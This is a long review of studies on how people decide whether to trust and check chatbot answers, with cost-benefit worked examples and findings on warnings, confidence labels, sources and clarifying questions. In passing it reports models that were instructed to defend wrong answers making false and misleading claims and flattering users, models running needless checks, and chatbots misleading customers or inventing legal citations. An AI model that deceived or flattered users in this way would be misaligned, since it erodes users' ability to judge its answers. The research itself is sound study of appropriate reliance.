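| Loss from an uncaught error | 10 minutes' walk | A $1,500 trip |
| Cost of checking | 2 minutes | 10 minutes, worth $5 |
| Average loss that a check prevents | 0.9 minutes | $71 |
| Check if the chatbot is wrong more often than | 22% | 0.35% |

Someone who asks a chatbot about a café and a visa should accept the café answer and check the visa answer, even if the chatbot is twice as likely to be wrong about the café, because a mistake about the visa would do more harm.

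The traveller also has to decide how thoroughly to check. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar rule for chains of AI agents that pass work to one another. A stronger check is worthwhile only if its extra cost is less than the additional loss it prevents. If a quick look at a travel website costs $1 of her time and catches 70% of errors, and checking the embassy's website costs $4 more and catches another 25%, the stronger check prevents a further $19 of loss on average, so she should use it.

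The same analysis shows that checking the chatbot's answer removes only the errors already in it. If the traveller is likely to fill in the visa form wrongly herself, even a perfect check has limited value.

Checking too much is also a mistake. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tested how well AI models decide when to check a collaborator's reliability before depending on it. Skipping the check was the better choice in 32 of 74 scenarios. In one of these, the check carried a penalty of 0.30 units and reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046, but six of the seven models still checked. Many other checks had no value because no possible result would have changed the decision, as when a traveller checks whether she needs her passport even though she will carry it anyway.

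To some extent, people seem to weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against what they might gain. Much earlier research attributed overreliance to mental shortcuts, but *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats it as partly a strategic choice of this kind. The participants who consulted the AI less when they could lose 10 cents fit this account. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 38% of respondents said they always verified a chatbot's information and 51% said they did so selectively. A quarter described deciding whether to check based on the likely consequences of an error. These answers are self-reported, and people may check less than they say.

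### Unknown and uneven error rates

To apply the rule exactly, a user needs to know how often the chatbot is wrong about this kind of question, which users seldom know. In extreme cases, the exact rate hardly matters. For example, the traveller should check her visa unless the chatbot gets fewer than one in about 285 such answers wrong, and few users could be confident of that.

The problem is greater for moderately important decisions. If an uncaught error would cost $100, and a $5 check catches 80% of errors, checking saves money on average when the chatbot is wrong more than 6.25% of the time. To decide whether to check, a user would have to know whether the chatbot's error rate was closer to 3% or 12%, and she could use it for months without finding out.

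Errors also cluster, so an accurate overall estimate can still mislead. Suppose a chatbot is right 99% of the time on nine-tenths of a user's questions and 59% of the time on the rest, which makes it 95% accurate overall. With the costs above, a user who applies the 5% average error rate to every question will never check. Yet the chatbot is wrong 41% of the time on the harder tenth, where each check would save her almost $28 on average, after its cost.

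Errors can also cluster by chatbot. According to Bot Mutiny, Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors in the study of voting information before the American midterm elections, so people who always used one of those two were much more likely to get a clear error than the average suggested.

Even users who know where the errors cluster may not be able to spot them. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, the chatbot made the same mistakes that people make by intuition, so checking whether an answer seemed right would not have helped much. To catch an error, users would have had to work through the puzzle.

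### Confidence and checking

AI advice can also make people more confident and therefore less likely to check. In the film experiment that measured confidence, people who had AI advice and no money at stake were 75.9% confident on average, which implies a 24% chance of error, but 90% of their answers were wrong.

For the traveller's visa, this would not change the decision, because even a 24% chance of error is far above the threshold. It would matter if checking took half a day and prevented only 40% of the possible loss on average. A user who thought the chance of error was 24% would then skip the check, while one who knew it was 90% might still do it.

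If checking an answer costs $40 and catches 80% of errors, and each uncaught error costs $100, checking is worthwhile only when the chatbot is wrong more than half the time.

In their third puzzle experiment, Shaw and Nave asked people to rate their confidence after every answer. On average, people were no less confident when the chatbot was set to be wrong than when it was set to be right. The ratings were still somewhat informative, since a rating 10 points higher went with 22% greater odds of a correct answer.

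People do not reliably check wrong answers more often than right ones, either. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found no significant difference in how often people looked things up after right and wrong answers from a language model when the model gave no indication of uncertainty. Someone who checks one answer in five, regardless of whether it is wrong, will examine only about a fifth of the errors. Choosing what to check by the stakes does not prevent this, but it directs checks to the answers where an error would do the most harm, and users often know how serious a mistake would be before they read the answer.

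## Whether experience corrects trust

Users might expect to learn how often a chatbot is wrong by using it. Good answers would raise their trust and bad ones would lower it, until their trust roughly matched the chatbot's reliability. Overreliance and underreliance would then mostly affect new users.

Experience can correct users' trust only if they see the system's errors and blame the system for them, and if its past accuracy predicts its accuracy on the next task.

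Suppose the owner of a café asks a chatbot for spreadsheet formulas, pricing advice and tax rules. A bad formula produces an absurd total, so she notices within seconds. If she raises the price of coffee on the chatbot's advice and sales drop, she may blame the weather or the new bakery across the street. She may not discover a wrong answer about deductible expenses until an audit two years later, if ever. Even if every formula works, she has learned little about how reliable the chatbot is on tax law.

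Learning is slow even when all three conditions hold. If a chatbot is wrong with probability e on each question, the chance that it gets n questions in a row right is (1 − e)ⁿ. A chatbot that errs one time in ten will get 20 in a row right about 12% of the time. To rule out an error rate of one in twenty with 95% confidence, a user would need to check 59 answers of the same kind and find no mistakes.

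Most users have much less information to judge by. Of the chatbot users Ryser and colleagues surveyed, 68% said they had come across a false but plausible answer, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. More than half of those who had noticed one recognised it by its poor quality, a method that would miss a well-written error. Some lost trust only during the survey, when the researchers showed them an example. One wrote, "Now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure."

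False answers left trust unchanged for 49% of respondents and reduced it slightly for 20% and a lot for 31%. Some people had expected errors from the start, so unchanged trust does not necessarily mean a failure to learn.

### Trust before and after the first errors

Two sets of experiments on older algorithms seem to disagree about how people respond to a machine's advice. In the first, *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore had 202 people guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice and let them guess again. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. On average, participants moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm and 30% when it was attributed to people. The algorithm also had more influence when participants forecast song rankings and romantic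 attraction. The researchers asked 119 academics to predict the result for attraction, and on average the academics expected advice from people to have more influence.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five studies in which people forecast how well business students had done or how American states ranked by airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts more accurately. Some participants saw the model's forecasts alongside the true answers before choosing whether the model's forecasts or a person's would determine their pay. In all four studies that varied this, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 741 people saw the model's forecasts next to a person's. The model did better for 83% of them, but the group was still among the least likely to choose it.

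The findings are compatible because one team measured trust before people had seen any forecasting results and the other measured how trust changed afterwards. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing any results, and 66% of people chose the algorithm's forecast over their own, while 88% chose it over another participant's. People can therefore trust an algorithm at first and still react strongly to its first mistakes.

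High expectations may explain part of that reaction. In the largest airline study, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. They expected to get about 17 right themselves and got 2. People who had seen both the model's results and their own had more accurate expectations, at 16 for the model and 9 for themselves.

Experience also made people's estimates of the model's error less accurate. The model's forecasts were off by about 4.4 ranks on average. People who had seen no results guessed 5.1, and people who had watched both forecasters guessed 6.5. The second group still thought the model was better than they were, since they put their own average error at 8.3 ranks, but fewer of them bet on it than in the first group. They had learned that the model was imperfect, but their bets should have depended on whether it was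 more accurate than they were.

Knowing the subject did not help either. Logg and colleagues also tested 70 American national security professionals, who made forecasts at work more often than the general public did. They gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of lay people when the advice came from an algorithm.

### Five conversations with an adviser

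Those algorithms gave a number with no argument for it, and in the 2015 studies people saw the true answer immediately afterward. A chatbot can argue for its answer, and users often aren't told whether it was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how people learn about this kind of adviser.

Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered those again. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table gives the share of participants who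 then adopted its answer.

| Experiment and adviser | Participants' view of the fifth question | Told the correct answers? | Adviser right 4 times out of 4 | Right 2 times | Right 0 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5, 123 students | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5, 128 students | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5, 106 students | Sure, and right | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
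| 3: GPT-4.5, 97 students | Sure, and right | No | 38% | | 48% |
| 4: GPT-5, 140 adults | Sure, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | |
| 4: Another person, 123 adults | Sure, right or wrong | Yes | 51% | 45% | |

In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and they followed advisers with better records more often. Even so, 61% followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times. This probably did them little harm, because they had been close to guessing. Across all groups, 51% answered the fifth question correctly before the conversation and 47% afterwards, but students' average confidence rose from 21% to 76%.

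In the second experiment, nobody told the students the correct answers, and the adviser's record made no difference. The students still noticed some difference between the advisers. During the first four conversations, they adopted the adviser's view in 83% of disagreements when the adviser was always right and 53% when it was always wrong. Afterwards, they also rated the always-right adviser as mistaken less often. Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. If so, users can resist an error without blaming the system for it.

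The third experiment randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not. This time, each student's fifth question was one they had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The percentages therefore show how many students gave up a right answer on its advice. Without feedback, 38% did so with the good adviser and 48% with the bad one, but this difference was not statistically significant, so it does not show that students preferred the bad adviser.

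Feedback helped the students whose adviser had been wrong, and only 21% of them gave up their right answer. But among students whose adviser had always been right, 67% gave up theirs, compared with 38% of those who had received no feedback. From the feedback, these students had correctly learned that the adviser had a good record. Learning this did not help them recognise its next error, and it made them easier to mislead.

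The adviser's arguments also affected whether students changed their answers. Other students in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from a source that had always been right, and 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong. Overall, conversations changed 42% of answers, compared with 17% for hints. A chatbot's explanations may therefore reduce some of the distrust that people showed in 2015 towards the forecasting model, which gave no explanations.

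### People and machines as advisers

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave all participants feedback. Across all the conversations, participants ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time. A good record also helped GPT-5 much more than it helped the human advisers.

The human advisers were other participants, who had to defend an answer the researchers had picked at random, often one the advisers themselves had rejected. The result therefore does not show that people would trust a chatbot more than a doctor or an accountant. Participants did not know whether their adviser was a person or an AI, although 94% of those talking to GPT-5 guessed correctly. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' messages.

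In first conversations where the adviser disagreed with the participant, GPT-5 changed the participant's mind 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is lost rather than gained. That conclusion fits the earlier research on algorithms, but it may be too strong. When they compared only conversations in which the adviser was equally likely to be arguing for a right or a wrong answer, GPT-5's success rate rose from 74% in the first conversation to 90% after four correct answers.

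The finding that people learn nothing without feedback comes only from students at one American university. They earned no money for right answers, and each had only five short conversations in one sitting. The researchers also told the models to argue for an assigned answer and allowed them to make false claims. An ordinary chatbot might hedge or back down when a user challenges a mistake, which would give the user a clue. But it would rarely be wrong four times in a row, so its users would have weaker evidence against it than these students had.

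### Habit and amateur testing

Months of use might teach people more than five conversations can, or might just get them used to accepting answers. Some people keep using chatbots after serious errors, and experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically, but neither fact shows which has happened.

In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who depend on generative AI are worse at judging it. They ran one experiment with 338 students and another with 563 online workers. Each participant saw a hospital's discharge instructions next to a GPT-4o version that was either accurate or contained deliberate medical errors. Participants could find the errors by comparing the two versions.

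People trusted the accurate versions more on average, but the difference was smaller among those who said they depended more on AI. In the second experiment, the published estimates imply that a person of average dependence trusted the accurate text about 0.20 points more on a five-point scale. The gap was about 0.66 points for someone whose dependence was one point below average, and slightly reversed for someone one point above.

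The researchers randomised the accuracy of the text but measured people's dependence on AI by questionnaire. Dependence may make people less critical, but people who find it hard to spot errors may also be more likely to become dependent. Some people may also agree with almost any statement in a questionnaire, and they would score high on both dependence and trust whatever text they had read. Few people gave the same response to every item, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

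Users could also look for errors deliberately. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to look for problematic, questionable or unfair answers from a chatbot. Across 551 conversations, participants often failed to find the problems they had expected. On average, they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found any problems.

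According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, many participants saw their trick questions as a way to audit the chatbot themselves. They tended to look for obvious problems, such as political favouritism or instructions for illegal acts. A person might confirm that the chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb and still miss a subtle social bias.

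A failed search for faults is good evidence only if the search would probably have found them. If f is the user's initial estimate of the chance that a chatbot has a certain fault, and d is the chance that her test would reveal it, then after a clean test the chance that the fault is there is

f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)]

Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance of a fault. If a test that catches 90% of faults finds nothing, her estimate should fall to about 9%, but if the test catches only 10% of faults, it should fall only to about 47%. If she treats the weak test as though it were the strong one, she will become much more trusting for almost no reason.

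It is harder to justify trusting a chatbot more after finding a fault, but someone who expected ten bad answers and found one could reasonably do so. Tolsdorf and colleagues, however, believe that participants relied heavily on surface cues, especially how well the chatbot performed and how useful it seemed.

### From one task to another

A user who judges a chatbot correctly on one task may still be wrong about the next. In people, some skills predict others. For example, an accountant who can explain how to value a company can almost certainly add up a column of figures. A language model can succeed at a task most people find hard and fail at one they find easy, so users who make the same inference about a chatbot may trust it with tasks it gets wrong.

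In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples in which people saw whether a model had answered one question correctly and then judged whether it would answer another correctly. The questions covered 79 tasks from two standard sets of language model tests. People's judgments followed consistent patterns, and language-processing software could predict them.

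The researchers then compared these expectations with the models' actual performance. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. This can happen because a strong model's successes encourage people to give it more work.

In an invented example, people see a weak model fail often, so they give it only 20 of 100 questions, and it gets 19 right and 1 wrong. They are more impressed by a stronger model and give it 80 questions, of which it gets 68 right and 12 wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the stronger model is much more useful. But if a wrong answer does more than about 4.5 times as much harm, people would be better off with the weaker model. The stronger model would probably have done better on the original 20 questions too, so the added harm comes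 from the other 60 questions people gave it.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may fail in fewer surprising places. But users would then see fewer examples of these failures, so they might not find them any easier to predict.

### When the model changes

What users learn about one model can make them too cautious or too confident with the next. The postgraduate who caught ChatGPT inventing references had good reason to stop asking it for them, but might miss useful help by still not asking when a later model rarely invents any.

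A model can also become harder to judge without making more errors. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 during Jones and colleagues' experiments, so they used GPT-5 in the fourth one. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 flattered participants in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in 8%. When told to defend a wrong answer, GPT-4.5 conceded 4.6% of the time and GPT-5 never did. In those conversations, GPT-5 made false statements about as often as GPT-4.5 (96% compared with 97%) but misleading ones more often (84% compared with 66%).

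Someone who had learned that GPT-4.5 sometimes backed down when it was wrong could have taken GPT-5's persistence as a sign that it was right. Each participant used only one model, so some of the differences between the models may come from the participants, and the experiments did not test how people adjust from one model to the next.

Learning slowly is a bigger problem when models change often. If the café owner checks two tax answers a week, she will need about seven months to collect 59, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. She could keep five tax questions whose answers she knows and ask them again after each update she hears about. That would probably reveal a very large drop in accuracy, but a model whose accuracy had fallen from 95% to 85% would still get all five right about 44% of the time.

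## Warnings, confidence labels, sources and other aids

Because users are slow to correct their trust through experience, developers and researchers have looked for ways to help them judge each answer as it appears. A chatbot can show a warning that it makes mistakes, a confidence level, an explanation of its answer or links to its sources. It can also ask users what they need, or make them think, before it shows an answer.

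Each of these aids should be judged by whether it helps users tell good answers from bad ones or only makes them accept more or less of everything. A warning can appear to work even if it only makes users accept less. Suppose a user disagrees with a chatbot on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the chatbot is right on about 80 of them. She accepts its answer 90% of the time without a warning and 60% of the time with one, but she can't tell its good answers from its bad ones in either case.

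| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed (overreliance) | 18 | 12 |
| Right advice rejected (underreliance) | 8 | 32 |
| Right final answers | 74 | 56 |

The warning cuts overreliance by a third, so it would look like a success in a study that counted only how many wrong answers she accepted. But underreliance quadruples, and she ends up with 18 fewer right answers. An aid that improved her discernment might cut her acceptance of wrong advice to 60% and leave her acceptance of right advice at 90%, which would give her 80 right answers.

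The value of a plain warning therefore depends on how often the chatbot is right. If it had been right about only 20 of the 100 questions, the same warning would have given her 18 more right answers.

### What users think "confidence" means

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested what they call factuality indicators, such as confidence labels and links to sources. They interviewed eight people, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151, all of them Americans who used generative AI.

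The interviewees, aged 16 to 29, agreed that a chatbot should state its confidence but disagreed about what that would mean. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer for her. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

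How people interpret a confidence label affects whether they check the answer. Someone who reads "85%" as the chance of being right should expect about one such answer in seven to be wrong, while someone who reads it as "already checked" has no reason to look further.

In Warren and colleagues' survey, 81% had noticed a false or inaccurate answer in the past 30 days. Almost everyone said they checked answers some of the time, but 39 of the 1,000 said they never did and only 14 said they always did. That is a much smaller share than in Ryser and colleagues' survey, perhaps because Warren and colleagues asked about seven separate ways of checking. People most often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot how confident it was was among the least common methods.

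Each participant in the experiment saw a screenshot of one question and its answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Some screenshots had no indicator. Others had a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a larger speech bubble, source icons, or source icons with wording such as "Plant experts agree". The researchers varied the stated confidence independently of whether the answer was right.

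Participants rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and of wrong ones at 3.63. They rated answers labelled high-confidence at 3.77 and those labelled low-confidence at 3.62. The labels were unrelated to correctness, but they affected ratings as much as correctness did, and about equally for right and wrong answers. If the labels had always been accurate and the two effects had added up, the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers would have doubled to about 0.3 points, which is still small.

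The type of indicator also had little effect on initial trust. Confidence labels and source icons produced slightly more trust than percentages, although most interviewees had preferred percentages. The average differences were 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations (d).

The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. After that, trust no longer differed significantly between indicators, but it differed greatly between right and wrong answers (d = 1.9). This is partly because participants now knew whether the answer was right, whereas a label only hints at it. Still, the result suggests that people readily change their trust when they get clear feedback, which chatbots can seldom give.

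Participants judged a single screenshot and made no decision, so the experiment did not measure reliance or checking. They also had little reason to study the label, whereas someone about to take a drug might pay it more attention. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot.

### General warnings

The simplest aid is a written warning that the chatbot may be wrong. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested one on 186 medical students in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. The students diagnosed three cases and then read an argument, supposedly from ChatGPT, for the other diagnosis. Students who saw the warning changed 15.9% of their diagnoses, compared with 15.3% for those who did not see it.

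The trial does not show that warnings fail for everybody. The students already gave the advice only about half the weight that people in earlier studies gave to advice, so a warning could hardly make them more cautious. Each case also fitted both diagnoses, so the trial could not measure whether the warning helped students tell good advice from bad. Its estimate was also too imprecise to rule out that the warning halved or doubled the odds of a change.

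Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a warning on people who took more advice. They had 400 Americans answer two difficult logic questions from the law school admission test and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was good and half bad.

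One group saw a reminder to verify the information. A second saw red or pink highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability. A third saw advice that supported an answer but left them to work out what it was. The table includes discernment (d′), calculated from the published rates. For the jars, good advice means an estimate closer to the truth than the participant's own, and following it means moving more than halfway towards that estimate.

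| | Logic: followed right advice | Logic: followed wrong advice | Logic: d′ | Jars: followed good advice | Jars: followed bad advice | Jars: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | 80% | 61% | 0.56 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | 74% | 53% | 0.57 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 80% | 58% | 0.64 |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 45% | 45% | 0.00 |

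On the logic questions, the reminder helped people reject bad advice without making them reject more good advice. It was the only aid that significantly improved Bo and colleagues' combined measure of appropriate reliance, and only on that task. The study tested three aids on several measures, so one barely significant result could be due to chance. Participants saw the reminder only a few times, and the researchers warn that people may learn to ignore it if it appears under every answer.

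Highlighting cut acceptance of wrong advice on the logic questions by 18 percentage points. It also cut acceptance of right advice by 14 points, though that drop was not statistically significant. If both drops are real, highlighting leads to more good decisions only when the chatbot is right in fewer than about 56% of its disagreements with users, a rate that a modern chatbot would often exceed.

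In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of how people respond to false chatbot answers. They distinguished between scepticism, checking and reliance, because someone can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it without finding the error. They concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study they cited, trying to direct people's attention to sources made them more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

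Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising. In another study that Blanchard and colleagues cite, such descriptions improved error detection and appropriate reliance in three domains. A warning about drug doses helps users decide which answers to check, which a warning about every answer can't do. The evidence is thin, and none of the studies in the review compared error-prone subjects with safer ones in the same experiment.

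### "I'm not sure, but…"

A chatbot can also express doubt about a particular answer. The best-known test, *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), is now dated because it used answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing gave in July 2023. Kim and four colleagues had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. The AI answered four of the questions correctly. For two of the groups, half of the AI's answers began with an expression of doubt.

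| | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Did their own internet search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 92.9% |

Only the first-person wording significantly improved accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, the gain came from less overreliance, although some overreliance remained. People without AI did about as well as the best group, probably because nearly all of them searched for the answer.

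The researchers placed the doubtful phrases at random, so the phrases gave no clue about which answers were wrong. People who saw the first-person wording were nearly as accurate on answers without it (73.6%) as on answers with it (75.7%). Seeing an occasional "I'm not sure" apparently made them more careful about every answer. The extra checking helped with an AI that was wrong half the time, but the same effort would catch fewer errors with a very accurate one.

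Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". Warren and colleagues found much smaller effects in 2026, possibly because people in their study rated a full answer in a screenshot and did not have to choose between accepting it and looking it up.

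### Explanations and sources

Explanations are supposed to let users inspect the reasons for an answer, and sources are supposed to let them check it elsewhere. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the two separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Each answer was right or wrong and came with or without an explanation, and with or without clickable sources.

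Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on right ones, though by less than explanations did. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. But users cannot count on contradictions to reveal wrong answers, because only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one.

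Other experiments also found that wrong explanations can do harm. Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 people check factual claims with either a language model's explanations or a search engine (*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, 2024). People using the explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but they relied on them too much when the explanations were wrong. Contrastive explanations, which give the case for and against a claim, reduced this overreliance but did not outperform the search engine. Showing explanations and search results together was no better than showing search results alone.

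A newer trial by Da Teng and colleagues (EndoAI, 2026) had a similar result. Misleading AI explanations significantly reduced junior medical students' diagnostic accuracy, but correct ones did not significantly improve it. The trial had 111 students in three groups, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources work better than explanations because sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without doing so. This fits an older experiment by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, in which people solved mazes with simulated AI advice. Explanations sometimes reduced overreliance on the advice. According to the researchers, an explanation helps if it makes checking the advice easier than doing the task.

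If showing the relevant passage beside a claim cut the cost of checking it from $5 to $1, checking would become worthwhile at an error rate one-fifth as high. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed asked for this kind of excerpt because it would show which part of the answer came from the source.

Easier checking does not guarantee a good check, as the physicians using CORA showed when they misjudged highlighted passages.

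Many people do not open sources. The estimates in *I'm Not Sure, But…* imply that people who saw no expressions of doubt clicked a link on about 3% of questions, yet they said they had used their own reading of the linked sources on about 75%. Some may have been referring to the text around the links. Yazan and colleagues found that checking depended more on the person than on the answer, and that some people always checked while others never did. Links, and the optional verification button that Liao and Sundar tested, may therefore mainly help people who would have checked anyway.

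### Clarifying questions

Chatbots increasingly ask about a user's needs before answering, which can make the answer more useful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that these questions can also make users less careful. They gave 180 people everyday decisions with stated requirements, such as choosing a smart lock that could be installed within a week. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences.

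Each person saw one answer that met all the requirements and two that each broke one of them. For example, an assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install a lock themselves and respect that choice, but recommend a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could find every mistake by comparing the answer with the requirements on the screen.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
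|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted an answer with a mistake unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct answers and 13 for flawed ones, so the questions mostly made people more willing to accept answers, correct or not. Some of that increase was justified. People who had answered questions asked for fewer changes based on personal taste, presumably because the AI's answers already suited them. Someone who rejected a correct answer might also have wanted a different option, so such rejections were not always underreliance.

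Among people who had answered the assistant's questions, 60% accepted an answer with a mistake in a part of the task the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people treated the parts they had been asked about as settled. Those parts of the answer also matched the preferences people had just stated, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a personalised answer.

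General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups. Yet 81% of those who had answered questions agreed that being asked made them trust the final answer more.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing designs deliberately slow people down by making them think about a problem before they can accept the AI's advice, for example by having them answer first. In the best-known study, from 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested such designs on nutrition decisions. The designs reduced overreliance, but Zheng and colleagues note that people liked deliberation-based designs less.

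Later work with language models gives a more mixed picture. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered before seeing the advice, which the researchers describe as a form of cognitive forcing. Because everyone did this, the results do not show what effect it had. The group that also had to work out the advice's unstated answer rejected more wrong advice on the logic questions, but followed good and bad advice equally often on the jar questions. Many of them apparently ignored the advice so that they would not have to do the final sum. Relative to their first attempt, they also spent nearly twice as long on the jar advice as people with no aid.

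Making people think therefore helps only if they think about whether the advice is right. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, payment and immediate feedback together helped people tell right advice from wrong, but an ordinary chatbot can rarely offer either.

Training people in advance does not fully protect them from being misled by AI errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose suggestions did not. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it helped.

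### Popularity and the cost of checking

Users often prefer aids that make them less careful. Clarifying questions raised users' satisfaction, but users also accepted more mistakes. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, accuracy improved, but users' willingness to use the system fell from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. Highlighted words led users to rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and to feel less confident after reading it. A developer that chose aids by satisfaction alone would probably keep the clarifying questions and remove the expressions of doubt.

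An aid can be both effective and well received. In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, and people thought answers with sources were better justified. Effectiveness and user reception have to be measured for each product. Microsoft, which sells AI assistants, advises designers to test measures meant to reduce overreliance with actual users, because these measures can backfire.

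Most of these aids also require users to check answers themselves. If a shop's chatbot gives 10,000 customers the same answer about refunds and each spends three minutes checking it, they spend a total of 500 hours checking a claim that one employee could have checked once. Developers cannot check every personal answer in advance, but they can connect the chatbot to verified documents or run an automated check before showing the answer. Zheng and colleagues suggest extra automated checks on the parts of an answer that follow from a clarifying question, where users are likely to look less closely.

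A disclaimer does not necessarily shift legal responsibility to the user. Blanchard and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Professionals have their own duty to check, and courts in several jurisdictions have penalised lawyers for filing citations that an AI had invented.

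### Why displayed confidence must be accurate

People respond to a label that marks an answer as high-confidence whether or not that confidence is justified, so the label's usefulness depends on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. The table shows two hypothetical labels for a chatbot that gets 80 of 100 answers right.

| | Informative label | Uninformative label |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers marked "high" | 72 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
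| Wrong answers marked "high" | 6 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Accuracy of answers marked "high" | 92% | 80% |
| Accuracy of answers marked "low" | 36% | 80% |

A user who accepted the "high" answers and checked the "low" ones would catch up to 14 of the 20 errors with the first label, by checking only 22 answers. With the second label, she would catch at most two errors, and the label might make her feel safer about the other 18.

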